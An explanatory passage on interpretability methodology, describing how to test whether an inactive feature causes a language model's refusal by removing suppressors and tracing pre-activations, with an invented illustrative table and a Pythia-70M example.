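The strongest evidence comes from finding out why the feature was off and changing that cause, for example by removing another feature that suppresses it or restoring a missing input. The feature should then activate without an injection, at a level set by the model, and the output should change. This tests the counterfactual claim much more closely than setting the activation by hand.

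A graph built to explain the output can leave out the steps that determine a feature's activation, so finding why a feature is absent may require a different graph. Mueller demonstrates this with a feature in the small open model Pythia-70M that promotes the next item in a sequence, such as 4 after 1, 2 and 3. In the original circuit, the feature appeared without any inputs. When Mueller built a graph to explain the feature's activation instead of the model's output, it included earlier features for individual numbers, sequences of numbers and increasing sequences. A researcher can do the same for an absent feature by tracing the inputs to its pre-activation.

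The invented results below extend the earlier example, in which a suppressor keeps off a feature that would otherwise have an activation of 3. They add the margin, which here is the logit of the answer minus the logit of the refusal.

| Run | Proposed feature | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Off | −4 |
| Remove the suppressor | On at 3 | +2 |
| Remove the suppressor, hold the feature at zero | Off | −3 |

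Removing the suppressor raises the margin by 6 and makes the model answer. When the researcher holds the proposed feature at zero, the same removal raises it by only 1. Most of the effect therefore depends on the feature becoming active. If the margin had still risen to +2, the suppressor would have affected the output by another route, and the proposed feature would have been a side effect.

The researcher has to test the whole chain because dependence doesn't always carry over from one step to the next. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He survives because he ducks, and he ducks because of the boulder, but he would also have survived without the boulder. In a model, a suppressor might keep "known answer" off while also suppressing a second cause of refusal. Removing the suppressor would turn on both "known answer" and the second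 cause, so the model would still refuse.

Mueller notes that dependence does carry over from the first cause to the outcome if every route between them passes through the intermediate step and the first cause can set that step to any of its possible values. A single feature in a large network is unlikely to meet these conditions, because information can usually take many other routes.

For Batkin, the "known answer" features seem to be off because the model has no familiar name to activate them. A researcher could inject earlier features for a familiar name and check whether the "known answer" features turn on, but would still have to decide what strength is natural for those earlier features. Adding facts about Batkin to the prompt avoids artificial activation, though it also changes other features. If both methods turn on the "known answer" features and stop the refusal, and holding those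 features at zero restores it each time, their absence becomes a much better explanation of the original output.
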